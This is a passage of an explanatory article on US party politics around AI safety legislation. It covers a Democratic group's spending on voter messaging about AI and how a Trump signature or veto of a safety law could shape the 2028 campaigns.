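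Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million on the midterms, announced another $1.1 million in November for research on how to talk to voters about AI. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty said that voters did not know whom to trust when the campaign began and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The group wants to keep that lead. However, the Republican Ron DeSantis, who is widely expected to run for president again, has also distanced himself from Trump on AI.

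These plans could work against a compromise. If Trump signs a safety law in 2027, Democratic candidates will have to campaign on strengthening a law he can claim as his own. If he vetoes one, they can offer voters a simple contrast, and AI safety could be a Democratic promise when the next administration begins. But Democrats will control Congress in 2027 and 2028, and Irwin and colleagues expect voters to judge them in 2028 on whether politicians did anything about AI.
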